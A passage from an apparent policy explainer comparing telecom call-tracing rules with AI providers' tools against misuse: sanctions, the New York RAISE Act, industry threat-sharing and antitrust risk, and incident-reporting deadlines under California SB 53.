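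Sanctions come closest to this. Once the US Treasury has sanctioned a foreign hacker, American companies generally can't do business with them. This works much less well against someone using a reseller's account than against a known person using their own name. Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, would have gone further for cloud computing by letting the Commerce Department forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign people, or for whole countries, if they were using American servers for hacking. Commerce included this power in a rule it proposed in January 2024 but never finalized.

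New York's AI register is much narrower than the phone database. It covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those companies are the easiest to find. The anonymous sellers behind most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues studied wouldn't have to register.

### Sharing names without breaking antitrust law

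AI companies have no tracing body, so they depend on tips from each other, such as the one from OpenAI that led Anthropic to the fake Kenyan tweets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, though no law requires them to.

Phone carriers have firmer legal ground for sharing customer data than AI providers do. Federal privacy law lets carriers disclose customer records to protect people from fraud, and Congress provided for a single group to trace calls. Even so, Bercu has asked Congress for immunity from nuisance lawsuits and a safe harbour for sharing data about fraud, because privacy rules can discourage carriers from sharing it.

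Antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors, adds another doubt for AI companies. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to slow AI development by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

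The lawsuit isn't about tracing customers, and a court could dismiss it without ruling on shared blocklists. It may still make company lawyers more cautious. The legal risk depends on what the companies do with the information they share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical data about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If Anthropic sends OpenAI the network addresses behind a fraud and OpenAI decides for itself what to do, the arrangement looks much like the sharing the agencies described. But if the companies agree that none of them will serve a certain reseller, the reseller could call the agreement a boycott, especially if the reseller undercuts their prices.

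A legal duty would remove most of this risk, because a carrier that obeys an FCC blocking order isn't conspiring with anyone. Antitrust experts seem to prefer something milder. Most of those who answered in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

AI's closest equivalents to the 24-hour rule are two state laws that set deadlines for reporting accidents and other serious failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

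These laws cover dangerous events rather than customers' identities, so a developer could meet both deadlines without checking any customer's name. California's definition includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. A convincing phishing email doesn't qualify, and the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't either.

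The deadlines also run from different events. A carrier has 24 hours from when somebody asks it about a call, so a victim or a police officer can start the process. A developer has 15 days or 72 hours from when it learns of the incident, and learning of it is the step that takes longest for AI misuse. The developer then reports to a state agency, which has no power to make the next company in the chain say where the request came from.
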